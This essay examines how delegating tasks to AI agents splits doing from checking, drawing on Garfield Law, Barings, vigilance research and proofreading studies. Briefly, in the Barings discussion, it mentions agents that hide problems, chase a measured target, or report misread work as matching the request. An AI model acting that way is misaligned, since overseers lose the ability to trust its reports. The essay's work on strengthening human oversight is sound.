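# Who does the work and who catches the mistakes: delegating tasks to AI without delegating the checking

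## Doing a task, checking it, and answering for it

Delegating a task to an AI system means giving it work that a person would otherwise do. At first people mostly delegated a question or a short draft. An AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, can take on a whole job, such as chasing an unpaid invoice through the courts or rewriting part of a computer program. The work still contains mistakes, so somebody has to find them and somebody has to bear the consequences of the ones that are missed. A person who does a job alone has both duties and rarely has reason to tell them apart. When an AI system does the job, those duties can fall to different people, or to nobody in particular.

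Garfield Law, a small English firm that recovers unpaid debts, is a working example. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) for England and Wales authorised it as the first firm to provide legal services purely through AI. Garfield's software writes the demand letters, prepares the court claim and guides the client through the small claims process up to trial. It is not allowed to propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing precedents, and it needs the client's approval for every step. Under the SRA's rules, named solicitors remain responsible for everything the software produces and "for anything that goes wrong".

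The *performer* is the person or machine that carries out the task. At Garfield that is the software. The *checker* is whoever is supposed to find the performer's mistakes before they do harm. In 2025 Philip Young, the firm's founder and a litigator by training, told the Law Gazette that he was personally checking every output. The client is also a checker, since nothing goes out without the client's approval, but a freelancer chasing a fee can confirm the dates and amounts in a claim more easily than its legal basis. The *answerable party* is whoever bears the blame, penalty or loss if a mistake gets through. At Garfield that is the named solicitors and, to some extent, the client, who would lose the money.

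The Gazette noted at the time that Young's arrangement could not last if the firm grew, and it did grow. By mid-2026 clients had started more than 600 claims, according to Garfield's own figure, cited in Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. One claim, for about £7,000 in unpaid freelance fees, went to trial in London in May 2026, and the client won. The Law Gazette reported that a junior barrister, instructed by the firm shortly before the trial, argued the case. Owens (2026), in *A British AI law firm just won a court case*, writes that the software prepared every trial document, including witness statements, without any involvement by a human lawyer. If that is literally true, no lawyer at the firm read those documents as Young had a year earlier, though the named solicitors were still answerable for them. But Owens may mean only that no lawyer drafted them.

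A checker can also fail to check. Goble's *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name* recounts a ruling of November 13, 2026, in which a Delaware judge fined a senior lawyer $2,500 for a brief full of quotations that an AI tool had invented. The lawyer chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm, which had trained more than 200 people and required an experienced lawyer to check AI output, paid nothing. The judge called the duty to check "personal and nondelegable". The lawyer had delegated the drafting but was still responsible for checking the brief and answering for it, and he did not check it. Spinellis's *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* states the general rule that managers delegate execution and keep accountability. However, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes a transfer of responsibility and accountability in its definition of delegation.

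### Four ways to divide the doing and the checking

Either a person or a machine can do a task, and either can check it, so there are four possible arrangements. Driving offers an example of each. Engineers grade driving automation by level, and a table in *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* shows who steers and sets the speed at each level and who monitors the surroundings.

| Performer | Checker | In office work | In driving |
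|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | A lawyer drafts a contract and rereads it | The driver steers and watches the road |
| Person | Machine | A spellchecker underlines a typing mistake | A blind-spot warning alerts the driver |
| Machine | Person | Young reads the letters that Garfield's software wrote | Level 2: the car steers and sets its speed, the driver monitors |
| Machine | Machine | An AI agent writes code and automated tests run on it | Level 3: the car steers, sets its speed and monitors |

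A blind-spot warning adds a check, but the driver still has to look. Level 2 automation instead takes over the steering, which gives the driver less to do, but the driver still has to watch for everything they would if they were steering.

Having a machine check a person's work is a very different job from having a person check a machine's. A practising lawyer describes both in Mondaq's *AI Didn't Replace Lawyers. It Gave Us The 48-Page Contract*. The lawyer likes to give an AI system a finished draft and ask what is missing. It returns six points, of which three are usually worthless, two are ones the lawyer has already considered and rejected, and the last is occasionally worth real research. Sorting them is quick for someone who wrote the draft and remembers why each clause is there. The lawyer also spends a good part of each week reading contracts that other people have generated with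 AI, in which a deal that needs five pages can run to thirty-five. These take more work to check because the lawyer didn't draft them and can't rely on memory. The lawyer writes that text has become almost free to produce, but that judgment still costs as much as it did before.

### How many mistakes get through

Two numbers determine how much a checker contributes. The error rate, *e*, is the share of the performer's outputs that contain a mistake that matters. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of those mistakes that the checker finds. The residual error is the share of outputs still wrong after checking:

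residual error = *e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 contracts and 100 of them contain one serious mistake each, so *e* is 10%. A checker who finds 70 of the 100 mistakes has a catch rate of 70% and leaves 30 faulty contracts, a residual error of 3%. The formula assumes that the checker correctly repairs every mistake found and introduces no new ones.

A catch rate of 70% may be generous. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) summarises a study by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute, in which 416 people judged an AI system's answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. People working alone caught 36.7% of the wrong answers, while people with an AI assistant caught 20.6%. Those rates may well not carry over to the 1,000 contracts, but if they did, reviewers working alone would miss 63 faulty ones and assisted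 reviewers would miss 79. The drop was not visible in the overall scores, because assisted people did better when the AI system's answer was right. Participants judged 62.5% of answers correctly on their own, and 61.7% or 64.5% with help, depending on which of two assistants they used. A firm that tracks only how often its reviewers reach the right verdict could therefore miss a large drop in *c*.

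Measuring *c* requires knowing where the mistakes are, which nobody knows in ordinary work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the user finds.

The error rate also depends on which mistakes count. Spellbook's *Humans Hallucinate too. 60% of Public Company Contracts Contain Errors* (2026) examined more than 3,000 contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It found drafting issues in 60% of them, but an average rate of high-risk issues of only about 3%, and for most purposes the second figure is closer to *e*. Spellbook sells contract-review software and used its own product to count the issues, so neither number deserves much weight. But the filings go back to 2005, long before AI systems drafted contracts, and lawyers very likely left some mistakes in them.

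### The vigilance trap

The *vigilance trap* is the position of someone who has delegated doing a task but must still catch mistakes by watching or reviewing the work. The phrase is a convenient label, not an established term. Searches of the web, news and research papers found no earlier use in this sense, but they may have missed one because search engines match exact phrases poorly.

The condition is well known. Researchers have described it as the out-of-the-loop performance problem and as automation complacency, the subject of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Lisanne Bainbridge described it in a 1983 paper as one of the ironies of automation, and *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her paper to AI agents.

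Several newer phrases cover neighbouring ground. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) is about skill: human control over AI may wear away the competence that control requires. The "reliability trap" in UXmatters' *Designing for Doubt* (2026) is about complacency, and how a dependable system encourages it. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, separates "verification burdens", which come from having too much to take in, from "vigilance atrophy", which comes from having too little, and adds that both can afflict the same person on the same day. A person can be in the vigilance trap with skills intact and a perfectly sensible level of trust, because the term describes only how the roles have fallen. Whether that position deserves to be called a trap depends on an argument with four premises:

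1. The machine's work contains mistakes that matter.
2. A person must catch them.
3. That person no longer does the work.
4. Such a person either catches too few of the mistakes or spends much of the saved time on checking.

If all four hold, the handover yields less saving or less correctness than the machine's performance suggests.

Experimental evidence supports the first premise for long pieces of work. Danjou's *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation* reports a simulation by Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research, who had 19 AI models edit documents from 52 professional fields over twenty interactions. The models made a change and then reversed it, and the researchers compared the result with the original. By the end, three of the strongest models of early 2026 had corrupted 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 was 50%. The errors were sparse but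 severe, so a reviewer could easily miss a serious one. Danjou points out that the measure is a proxy for accumulated drift and gives no error rate for any particular job. Newer models may do better, but the premise requires only that *e* be too high to ignore, and a rate well below 25% would meet that condition.

The second premise can rest on a rule, as it did for the lawyer in Delaware, or on a contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that the commercial terms of one large AI provider make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term settles only who is answerable, so the customer could check nothing and absorb the losses. Most customers will want oversight, which Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes as supervising agents so that people can recognise their failures. At present, a person usually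 does this. The second premise is also the one to dispute for anyone who thinks that a second machine could do the checking, or that much of the work needs no check.

The third premise is true by definition, since the person has handed the work over. It matters because doing a task teaches you things about it that reading the result may not. Young had been a lawyer for more than twenty years before reading Garfield's letters. A solicitor who had only ever approved such letters would have less experience to draw on when reading them.

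The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to write a contract. Those hours produce both a text and *correctness assurance*, the work and evidence that justify relying on a result, including finding and fixing its mistakes. If an AI agent delivers a comparable text after one hour of the lawyer's instructions, the lawyer appears to save nine hours. If a careful check takes six, the real saving is three. If the lawyer instead skims the text in one hour, the saving is eight, but more mistakes reach the client. These hours are invented, but they show that the real saving depends on the *verification cost*, the time, effort and expertise needed to check a piece of work, which varies enormously between tasks. Tomašev and colleagues list verifiability among the basic properties of a task. They contrast formal mathematical proofs, which a computer can check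 automatically, with open-ended research, which needs expensive, labour-intensive oversight. The fourth premise is false for tasks like the proof, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

The conclusion is also more modest than the word "trap" implies. Three hours saved on a ten-hour contract is still a saving, but the benefit of a handover can't be worked out from the machine's speed and error rate alone.

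### Why this is not an argument against machines

None of the four premises requires the machine to be worse than a person. In a made-up example, a lawyer makes a serious mistake in 4% of contracts and finds half of those mistakes on rereading, which leaves mistakes in 2% of contracts. An AI system makes such mistakes in only 3% of contracts, but the same lawyer finds just a fifth of them when reading text that someone else produced, which leaves mistakes in 2.4%. The client gets slightly worse contracts even though the AI system makes fewer mistakes than the lawyer. An objection based only on distrust of the machine's work would fail here, because its initial error rate is lower.

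Improving the machine does not automatically fix this, because the checker's performance may depend on the machine's. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what it costs an organisation to keep people attentive. When an AI system rarely errs, its reviewers spend their effort on outputs that are almost always correct, and the pay needed to keep them checking carefully rises sharply as the system becomes more reliable. An employer who does not pay more should expect a lower catch rate, *c*. If the error rate, *e*, halves from 10% to 5% while *c* drops from 80% to 60%, the residual error stays at 2%.

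This has a limit, because the residual error can never exceed *e*. Once the machine's own error rate falls below what the answerable party can tolerate, nobody needs to catch the remaining mistakes and the second premise fails. At the other extreme, a machine that errs constantly keeps its checker alert, though people will more likely stop using it. The argument is strongest in between, where mistakes are too serious to ignore but too rare to keep a checker attentive.

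## Why checking is given to someone else, and what that person lacks

Organisations separated doing from checking long before AI systems existed. In a bank, one department makes trades and another confirms and settles them. Companies hire outside auditors to examine accounts their own staff prepared, and publishers hire editors to read what authors have written. Like someone reviewing an AI agent's output, these checkers must catch mistakes in work they didn't do. Few people would call an auditor's job a trap, so not having done the work can't be the whole problem.

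Organisations have two main reasons for giving the checking to someone other than the performer. A performer who misunderstood an instruction will probably misunderstand it again when rereading the result, so the rereading is not an *independent check*, meaning one that doesn't tend to fail where the performer made mistakes. A performer who does notice a mistake may also want to hide it, especially if admitting it would mean losing a bonus or a job.

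### The trader who settled his own trades

The collapse of Barings, a London bank more than 230 years old, is the standard example of what can happen when the same person does the work and checks it. Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of its Singapore futures subsidiary in 1992. Barings authorised him to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which was low-risk because it left no open bets on which way prices would move. He made such bets anyway, mostly on Japanese shares and government bonds, and lost money on them.

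Leeson also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades. A back office can notice when a trader's account of the day doesn't match the transactions. Because Leeson controlled this one, he could alter the number and details of his trades and move the losses into secret accounts. The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) contains the findings of Britain's inquiry. According to a summary in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), the unrecognised losses passed £200 million by the end of 1994, a year for which the draft accounts showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million. Two months later the losses had reached £827 million, and closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. The group's recorded capital was about £350 million.

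The Institute of Internal Auditors Australia calls the failure to separate Leeson's two jobs "an almost criminal blunder". But Barings had other checkers, and they missed the losses too. Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, described their failures to Parliament (Hansard, 1995). London sent Singapore the money that covered the losses without independently checking the requests or trying to match them to known trades. Managers seem to have thought they were lending to clients, yet they didn't ask why they had apparently lent more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million. Internal auditors recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, but Barings did not act on the advice. The outside auditor of the Singapore subsidiary judged its controls satisfactory.

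Adding checkers did not help much when each could assume that someone else was watching. Leeson reported through several lines of management, and Clarke told Parliament that no one at Barings accepted responsibility for his activities for the whole of 1994. The inquiry concluded that a number of people had failed to do their jobs properly, and it did not blame the complexity of the trading.

Spinellis applies the Leeson case to AI agents because a delegate may hide problems or pursue the measured target at the expense of the intended one. The comparison is limited because Leeson deceived his employer deliberately, while most mistakes in AI output can be explained without deception. But someone doing a task can defeat a check without intending to deceive. If an AI agent misreads a request, writes a program based on that misreading and then reports that the program does what the user asked,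 the report will probably contain the same misreading. A user who relies on the report is letting the agent check its own work, as Leeson's employer did by letting him settle his own trades.

### What the performer knows

Separation also has a drawback, because someone who does a task learns things that the result doesn't contain. For example, a lawyer drafting a supply contract might assume that all deliveries will stay within one country, because the client's email implied it. She spends an afternoon on the liability clause because two definitions conflict. She tries a fixed price, then drops it when she works out how a rise in fuel costs would affect her client. In the finished contract, the price formula and liability clause look as settled as the clause on notices. A colleague who checks it can't see that the liability clause needs much more time than the notices clause. The colleague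 may not notice the assumption about deliveries at all, because the contract never mentions customs duties.

When the drafter is a person, the colleague can make up for some of this by asking what worried her, and her hesitation may itself be informative. A person can ask an AI agent the same question, but the answer is another output that may be wrong. Spinellis adds that agents don't normally keep reliable memories of past work, so someone who asks a month later may get a reconstruction based on the finished text.

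The person checking an AI agent's work usually gave it the instructions, so they know what the work is for, which an outside auditor may not. This helps them spot a result that misses the purpose. It also makes the check less independent, because a user who left a necessary fact out of the instructions may not notice that it is missing from the result.

Psychologists have studied one narrow part of the performer's advantage, memory. In a typical experiment on the generation effect, participants read some word pairs in full and complete others themselves, for example by filling in *hot–c___*. Later they recall more of the words they produced than of those they only read. *The generation effect* (2007) combined 445 measurements from 86 studies and put the average benefit at 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who produced the words would outscore about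 66% of people who only read them. The benefit varied considerably with the type of task. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, by McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, later analysed a larger set of 310 experiments from 126 articles to compare explanations of the effect.

This research supports the idea that a drafter will remember more of a contract than someone who has only read it. But the experiments tested recall of words from a list, which is very different from remembering why a clause excludes indirect losses, and no one had to find mistakes. Remembering a text well could even make its mistakes harder to find, if the reader sees what they remember instead of what is on the page.

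### Proofreading one's own text and other people's

Experiments on proofreading test that possibility more directly. In one from 1993, participants spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. After a 20-minute break, they proofread one of three things: their own essay, another participant's unfamiliar essay, or another participant's essay after studying a correct version of it. The errors included real words in the wrong place, such as "like" for "life". People found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones. But they did better on another person's essay when they had studied a correct version first. After a second experiment, with two weeks between writing and proofreading, the researchers concluded that the writers' problem was probably extreme familiarity with the text, and that having written it mattered only because it made them so familiar with it.

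Other results favour familiarity. *Proofreading familiar text* builds on a 1983 finding that people with limited time detected more spelling errors in passages they already knew. In its own experiments, readers of familiar passages were both faster and more accurate. They did not gain speed by skipping over the words or their meaning, and the paper's preferred explanation is that familiar text leaves readers more attention to spare. In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, 36 people each wrote an essay, then searched for a particular letter in their own essay and in someone else's. They missed the letter less often in their own.

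That last result seems to contradict the 1993 experiment, since here the writers did better on their own text. The difference between the tasks may explain this. Someone searching for a letter doesn't have to notice that a word is wrong, so strongly expecting certain words does little harm. But a writer who expects "life" and sees "like" has to overcome that expectation to notice the error. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the idea that familiarity helps up to a point and then hurts.

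The evidence is mixed on how well someone can check an AI system's draft that they haven't seen before. That reader is free of the writer's expectations but lacks the help that people got from studying a correct version. Participants in the experiments also looked for misprints and letters in short texts, while the mistakes that matter most here are ones like a wrong assumption in a perfectly spelled draft. Knowing why a clause is there should help far more with catching a wrong assumption than a misprint, but none of these studies measured that.

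Readers also can't easily tell how well they have checked. *Metacognition and proofreading* (2019) tested younger and older adults. The two groups detected errors equally well and judged their own performance with similar accuracy, but both were overconfident overall. A reviewer's feeling of having been thorough is therefore weak evidence of what share of the errors they caught.

### Is checking easier than doing?

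A checker who lacks the performer's knowledge might still do well when a task is much easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification and gives sudoku and crosswords as examples.

Sudoku is one of the easiest cases for giving the checking to someone else. In *The P vs NP problem*, Bonato describes checking a solution by scanning the rows, columns and three-by-three boxes to see whether each contains every digit from 1 to 9. That takes 27 short scans, plus a quick look to confirm that the solver didn't change the printed clues. A child could do it without knowing how the solver found the answer or how long it took.

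Mathematicians study the gap between solving a problem and checking a solution as the question of P versus NP. Roughly, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions a computer can check efficiently. Nobody knows whether the two are the same or, as Scientific American puts it, whether the asymmetry "is real or an illusion". Even a proof that solving can be much harder than checking would not show that delegated work such as contracts or building plans is easy to check, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

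In an announcement of his essay that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX reposted, Wei gives adding two 900-digit numbers as an example of a task that is about as hard to check as to do. A wrong digit in the total looks like any other digit, so the checker has to work through every column, either by adding the numbers again or by subtracting one of them from the total to see whether the other is left. Old bookkeeping shortcuts based on adding up the digits are quicker, but they miss some mistakes, such as two swapped digits. A computer can repeat the sum almost instantly, though, and redoing the work is a good check when the work took little effort in the first place.

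A legal brief with citations requires several checks, and some take much longer than others. To find out whether a quotation is real, the checker opens the cited case and looks for the words, which takes minutes. The Delaware lawyer whose brief contained invented quotations could have caught them this way. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer, because someone has to read it, and competent lawyers may disagree about what it stands for. To find out whether the brief leaves out a decision that the other side will use, the checker has to search the case law again.

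Software design is even harder to check, because people may not agree on what a good result would be. In *Why verification results in higher quality code*, ezyang (2012) writes that no one knows what "correct" means for any reasonably complicated system, and that even a settled definition keeps changing. That is too strong for many parts of a program, since everyone agrees that a payment system must not charge a customer twice. It is closer to the truth for the overall design, where a reviewer has to judge whether the structure will cope with ten times as many users or a feature nobody has requested yet. To do that, the reviewer has to think through the alternatives, much as the designer did.

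| What the checker must establish | Is there an agreed standard? | Would a mistake be visible? | Can the checker avoid redoing the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A completed sudoku is valid | Yes | Yes, on the grid | Yes |
| The sum of two 900-digit numbers is right | Yes | No | No |
| The quotations in a brief are real | Yes | Yes, beside the cited case | Yes |
| The brief omits no important precedent | Partly | No | Mostly not |
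| A software design will suit its users | No | Often only after years of use | Only in part |

Checking is easy when people agree on the standard, mistakes show up on inspection or in a simple comparison, and the checker doesn't have to repeat the work. Formal proofs that a computer can check meet all three conditions. Most professional work meets them only for some kinds of mistake, so a single estimate of the effort needed to check a contract or a brief can mislead. A reviewer who has confirmed every quotation in a brief has done the easy part of the checking and may feel that the whole brief is sound.

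Whoever does a task can make it easier to check by handing over more than the result. Suppose someone multiplies the primes 89 and 97 and hands over only the result, 8,633, with the claim that it is the product of two primes. The checker must look for a divisor, and if she tries the primes in order, she won't find one until she reaches 89 on her 24th attempt, so checking is harder than the original multiplication. If she is also given 89 and 97, she only has to multiply them and quickly confirm that both are prime. For a 600-digit product of two large primes, no publicly known method on today's computers would find the factors in a reasonable time, but a computer given the factors could check the claim almost at once.

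Many of the things a performer knows can make checking easier, as those two factors do. A brief is easier to check if it gives the page for each quotation and not just the name of the case, and a contract is easier to check if it comes with a list of the assumptions behind it. The person who delegates can ask for such evidence and send back work that lacks it. The work still needs checking, since a page reference may also be wrong, but the checker can compare instead of having to search.

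### Mistakes that are missing from the page

Evidence of this kind helps much less with omissions. Suppose a contract has 40 clauses, but none covers what happens if the supplier goes bankrupt. A checker can read all 40, find each of them correct and still approve a faulty contract. To notice the gap, she has to set the text aside and work out what the deal needs, which was a large part of the drafter's job, then compare her list with the contract.

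*The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2005) describes a similar imbalance in computer security. A break-in, for instance, shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. The claim that a contract omits nothing important is of the same type, because it covers everything that might have been included. It is less difficult to support than the claim that a computer system under attack is secure, because nobody is searching for the contract's worst gap, at least until there is a dispute.

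The usual remedy is a checklist, whose author does part of the checker's thinking in advance. If the firm's list for supply contracts includes bankruptcy, the checker can confirm in seconds that the clause is there. But the list covers only the omissions that previous drafters have learned to expect, so it will not mention an unusual feature of this particular deal, such as a supplier who depends on a licence that expires next year.

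However, judging a possible omission is often quick once someone has pointed it out, as it is for the lawyer who asks an AI system what is missing from a finished draft. When an AI system writes the draft and a person must find the gaps, the person has the slower part of the job and less knowledge to do it with.

### When separation protects

The comparison with banks and auditors therefore works only if the checker of an AI system's output has what a good auditor has. Barings had people whose job was to check, and a person reviewing an AI agent can lack much of what they lacked.

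A reviewer may lack records that the performer did not produce. Managers in London relied largely on information from an office that Leeson ran. Clarke told Parliament that managers who examined this information should have discovered that it was meaningless, and that London had some information about the hidden account but never analysed it. An AI agent's summary of its own work is also a record that the performer produced. A bank statement, the original email from the client or an automatic log that the agent can't edit gives the reviewer something to compare the work with. If the agent claims to have paid an invoice, the bank statement will show whether the money left the account.

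The checker also needs time, and the work has to wait until the check is finished. Leeson traded without authority for about two and a half years, but around a quarter of the eventual gross losses came on a single day. The inquiry thought more thorough tests by the London auditors would probably have revealed how little support there was for the requests for money, but the auditors had not finished the 1994 audit when the bank failed. AI agents make the timing harder because, as Spinellis points out, they can make thousands of changes before a person would complete one. He recommends review gates, which hold the work until someone approves it, and actions that are easy to reverse. Being able to reverse a mistake gives the checker more time but does not make the mistake easier to see.

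Records are of little use to someone who can't interpret them. The inquiry's first lesson for managers was to fully understand the businesses they manage. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that senior managers in London did not appear to realise how much money the authorised trades would require as deposits at the exchanges, which helps explain why the large requests for money from Singapore didn't alarm them. Nor did it surprise them that a supposedly low-risk activity at one point brought in over 60% of the revenue from the group's worldwide derivatives business. Spinellis cites Boeing, which relied on a large network of suppliers to build major sections of its 787 airliner. The programme ran nearly three years late, and in his account the outsourcing weakened Boeing's ability to see and fix problems at their source. He advises organisations to keep enough expertise to specify the work,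 judge its quality and replace the supplier, but a person who only ever checks may lose that expertise over time.

Finally, a checker needs the authority to refuse. The internal auditors at Barings identified the central weakness about six months before the collapse, but they could only recommend a change. The people in London who could have stopped funding the Singapore office kept sending money until the total reached twice the group's capital. Garfield Law's clients have the authority to refuse, but often lack the legal knowledge to use it well. A reviewer inside a firm may instead lack time. If an employer lets a reviewer reject any letter but expects 200 decisions in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has less than two and a half minutes for each, which will often be too little to find out that a letter is bad.

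## Why people miss mistakes that are rare

A reviewer with enough time, reliable records and the authority to refuse can still look straight at a mistake without noticing it. Psychologists have studied such failures since the Second World War, mostly by asking people to watch or search for something that seldom appears. They have found that people miss a larger share of targets as a watch goes on, and also when targets are rarer, even at the start of a watch. Either effect would lower a checker's catch rate, *c*.

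### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 Britain's air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He designed a test, published in 1948, that reproduced little of the job except its monotony. As Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, one equal step every second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip, so about 99 movements in 100 needed no response.

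Although the task was easy, people lost roughly 10 to 15% of their efficiency within half an hour, and those who watched for two hours did not recover. Psychologists call this fall in detection the *vigilance decrement*. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pattern as a steep early drop followed by a slower decline or a plateau.

Mackworth also tested ways to prevent this decline. People who took a 30-minute break after the first half-hour recovered completely. Another group did worse overall because they were waiting for a telephone call while they watched, but when the call came after an hour, with a message to try harder, their performance rose sharply. He told a third group to expect more skips whenever a second display showed an aircraft in a danger zone, and the warning made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in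 *The vigilance decrement*, count the telephone call as a useful interruption. They add that telling people how well they were doing could also reduce or remove the decrement, while urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Reminding reviewers how serious a missed mistake would be probably won't help much on its own.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A checker who starts missing more mistakes may have become worse at telling good work from bad, or more reluctant to object. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide under uncertainty, separates the two.

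Suppose a reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about every contract she reads. Faulty contracts make her more suspicious on average, but a sound contract with odd wording may worry her more than a faulty one that reads smoothly. Her *sensitivity* is the difference between her average suspicion of faulty contracts and her average suspicion of sound ones, measured in standard deviations. Her *threshold* is how suspicious she must be before she calls a contract faulty.

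Suppose a reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of contract, and the averages are two standard deviations apart. With a threshold halfway between them, she flags 84% of the faulty contracts and 16% of the sound ones. By late afternoon she might have raised her threshold by one standard deviation, so that she flags 50% of the faulty contracts and only 2% of the sound ones. Or her threshold might stay where it was while her sensitivity halves, in which case she also flags 50% of the faulty contracts, but still 16% of the sound ones. Her catch rate is the same in both cases, so an employer would have to look at her false alarms to know which had happened.

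If a reviewer misses faulty contracts because her threshold for flagging them has risen, telling her to flag anything doubtful should help her catch them again, though it will also produce more false alarms. If she has become less able to tell faulty contracts from sound ones, the same instruction will make her flag many more sound contracts for each extra faulty one, and rest is likely to help her more.

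Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of these explains the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate's history of the field shows that thresholds usually rise during a watch, but it is harder to establish that sensitivity also falls. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a fall in the vast majority of them, but later critics pointed out a flaw in many such measurements. Participants often raise almost no false alarms to begin with, so if their threshold rises, only their detections can drop much, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. Lapses of attention, such as daydreaming, can also make sensitivity seem to fall when it hasn't. Klein and Feltmate accept these criticisms but think it would be wrong to dismiss every measured loss of sensitivity.

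One explanation for the rising threshold is that people begin a watch expecting more targets than there are, then report fewer as they learn how seldom one appears. This adjustment is reasonable, but it means that a checker who correctly learns that mistakes are rare will let more of the doubtful cases through.

### Watching the road for an automated car

Drivers of partly automated cars have much the same job as Mackworth's participants, since the car steers and they watch for what it can't handle. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people watch for road hazards in a simulator for 40 minutes. The share of hazards they detected fell steeply during the drive, and their reactions slowed. Participants also reported a high workload and stress, and found it hard to stay engaged.

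Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) gives figures from a follow-up study, co-authored by DeLucia, that tested 60 licensed drivers. The drivers had to spot vehicles sticking out into their lane at intersections and tell them apart from vehicles that had stopped safely. About one stopped vehicle in 19 was dangerous. The drivers' accuracy dropped by 7 to 21% over 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes it was 88% at best, so the drivers missed some hazards before they had much time to tire.

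The simulated road was foggy, and each stopped vehicle was visible for only about a third of a second. The measured rates are therefore a poor guide to how many hazards a driver would miss on a clear day. The decline over time is better evidence, because the difficulty stayed the same throughout the drive.

### When there is less to find

People also miss rare things when they haven't been watching for long. In visual search experiments, people look for a target object in a picture that stays in front of them until they decide. The share of pictures that contain the target is its *prevalence*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed quadrupled when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. Untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when prevalence is 10% or lower, according to *Individual differences predict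 low prevalence visual search performance*.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed around 30% of the cancers in ordinary practice, a much higher percentage than in the single session. Some of the difference may come from the setting, since people may read more carefully when they know they are being tested. But the cancers were the same, so harder cases can't explain the gap.

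*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes what people do differently when targets are rare. They look at fewer objects in each picture, decide more quickly that nothing is there, and need more evidence before they report a target. They therefore never look at some of the targets they miss, and asking them to report targets on less evidence would not help with those.

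Making people slow down is not enough either. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was interrupting the ordinary work with bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether their answers were right. This also increased false alarms, which in a hospital can mean recalling healthy patients. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn and notes that drivers are also less likely to notice hazards when hazards become rare.

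For someone who checks a machine's output, prevalence is the machine's error rate, *e*. If these experiments carry over to this kind of checking, mistakes become easier to miss as the machine improves, because they become rarer.

### When someone else has already checked

A checker also learns from the performer's record. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The marks were always right for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter five of the 24 defects had no mark. The students who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five (66%), and those who worked alone found 4.2 (about 85%).

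The students with the robot spent as long on the boards as the others, uncovered about as much of each picture, and said they had worked hard. The researchers suspect that these students looked at the defects without properly taking them in. A manager who measured only the time spent on each board could not have told the groups apart.

The experiment was small, and it had no group whose robot made mistakes from the start, so it could not separate the effect of a faultless record from the effect of having another inspector. An earlier study of document checking separates the two better. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, reports that people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors than people who worked alone. This did not happen when the colleague was less reliable.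 In a separate experiment on inspecting metal parts, one group was told that the first inspector was highly experienced, although that inspector found only 66% of the flaws. The group detected as many flaws as people who were told nothing about the inspector's experience. Seeing the inspector's work seems to have affected them more than hearing about the inspector's experience.

Psychologists use the term *social loafing* for people putting less effort into a shared task than they would alone. This is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a colleague performs well, or when two people do the same thing. All of these can apply to a second checker. In theory, two independent checkers who each catch 70% of mistakes would together catch 91%, because the second would find 70% of the 30% that the first missed. But in one simulated chemical plant, two people together verified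 no more of an automated system's decisions than one person did alone.

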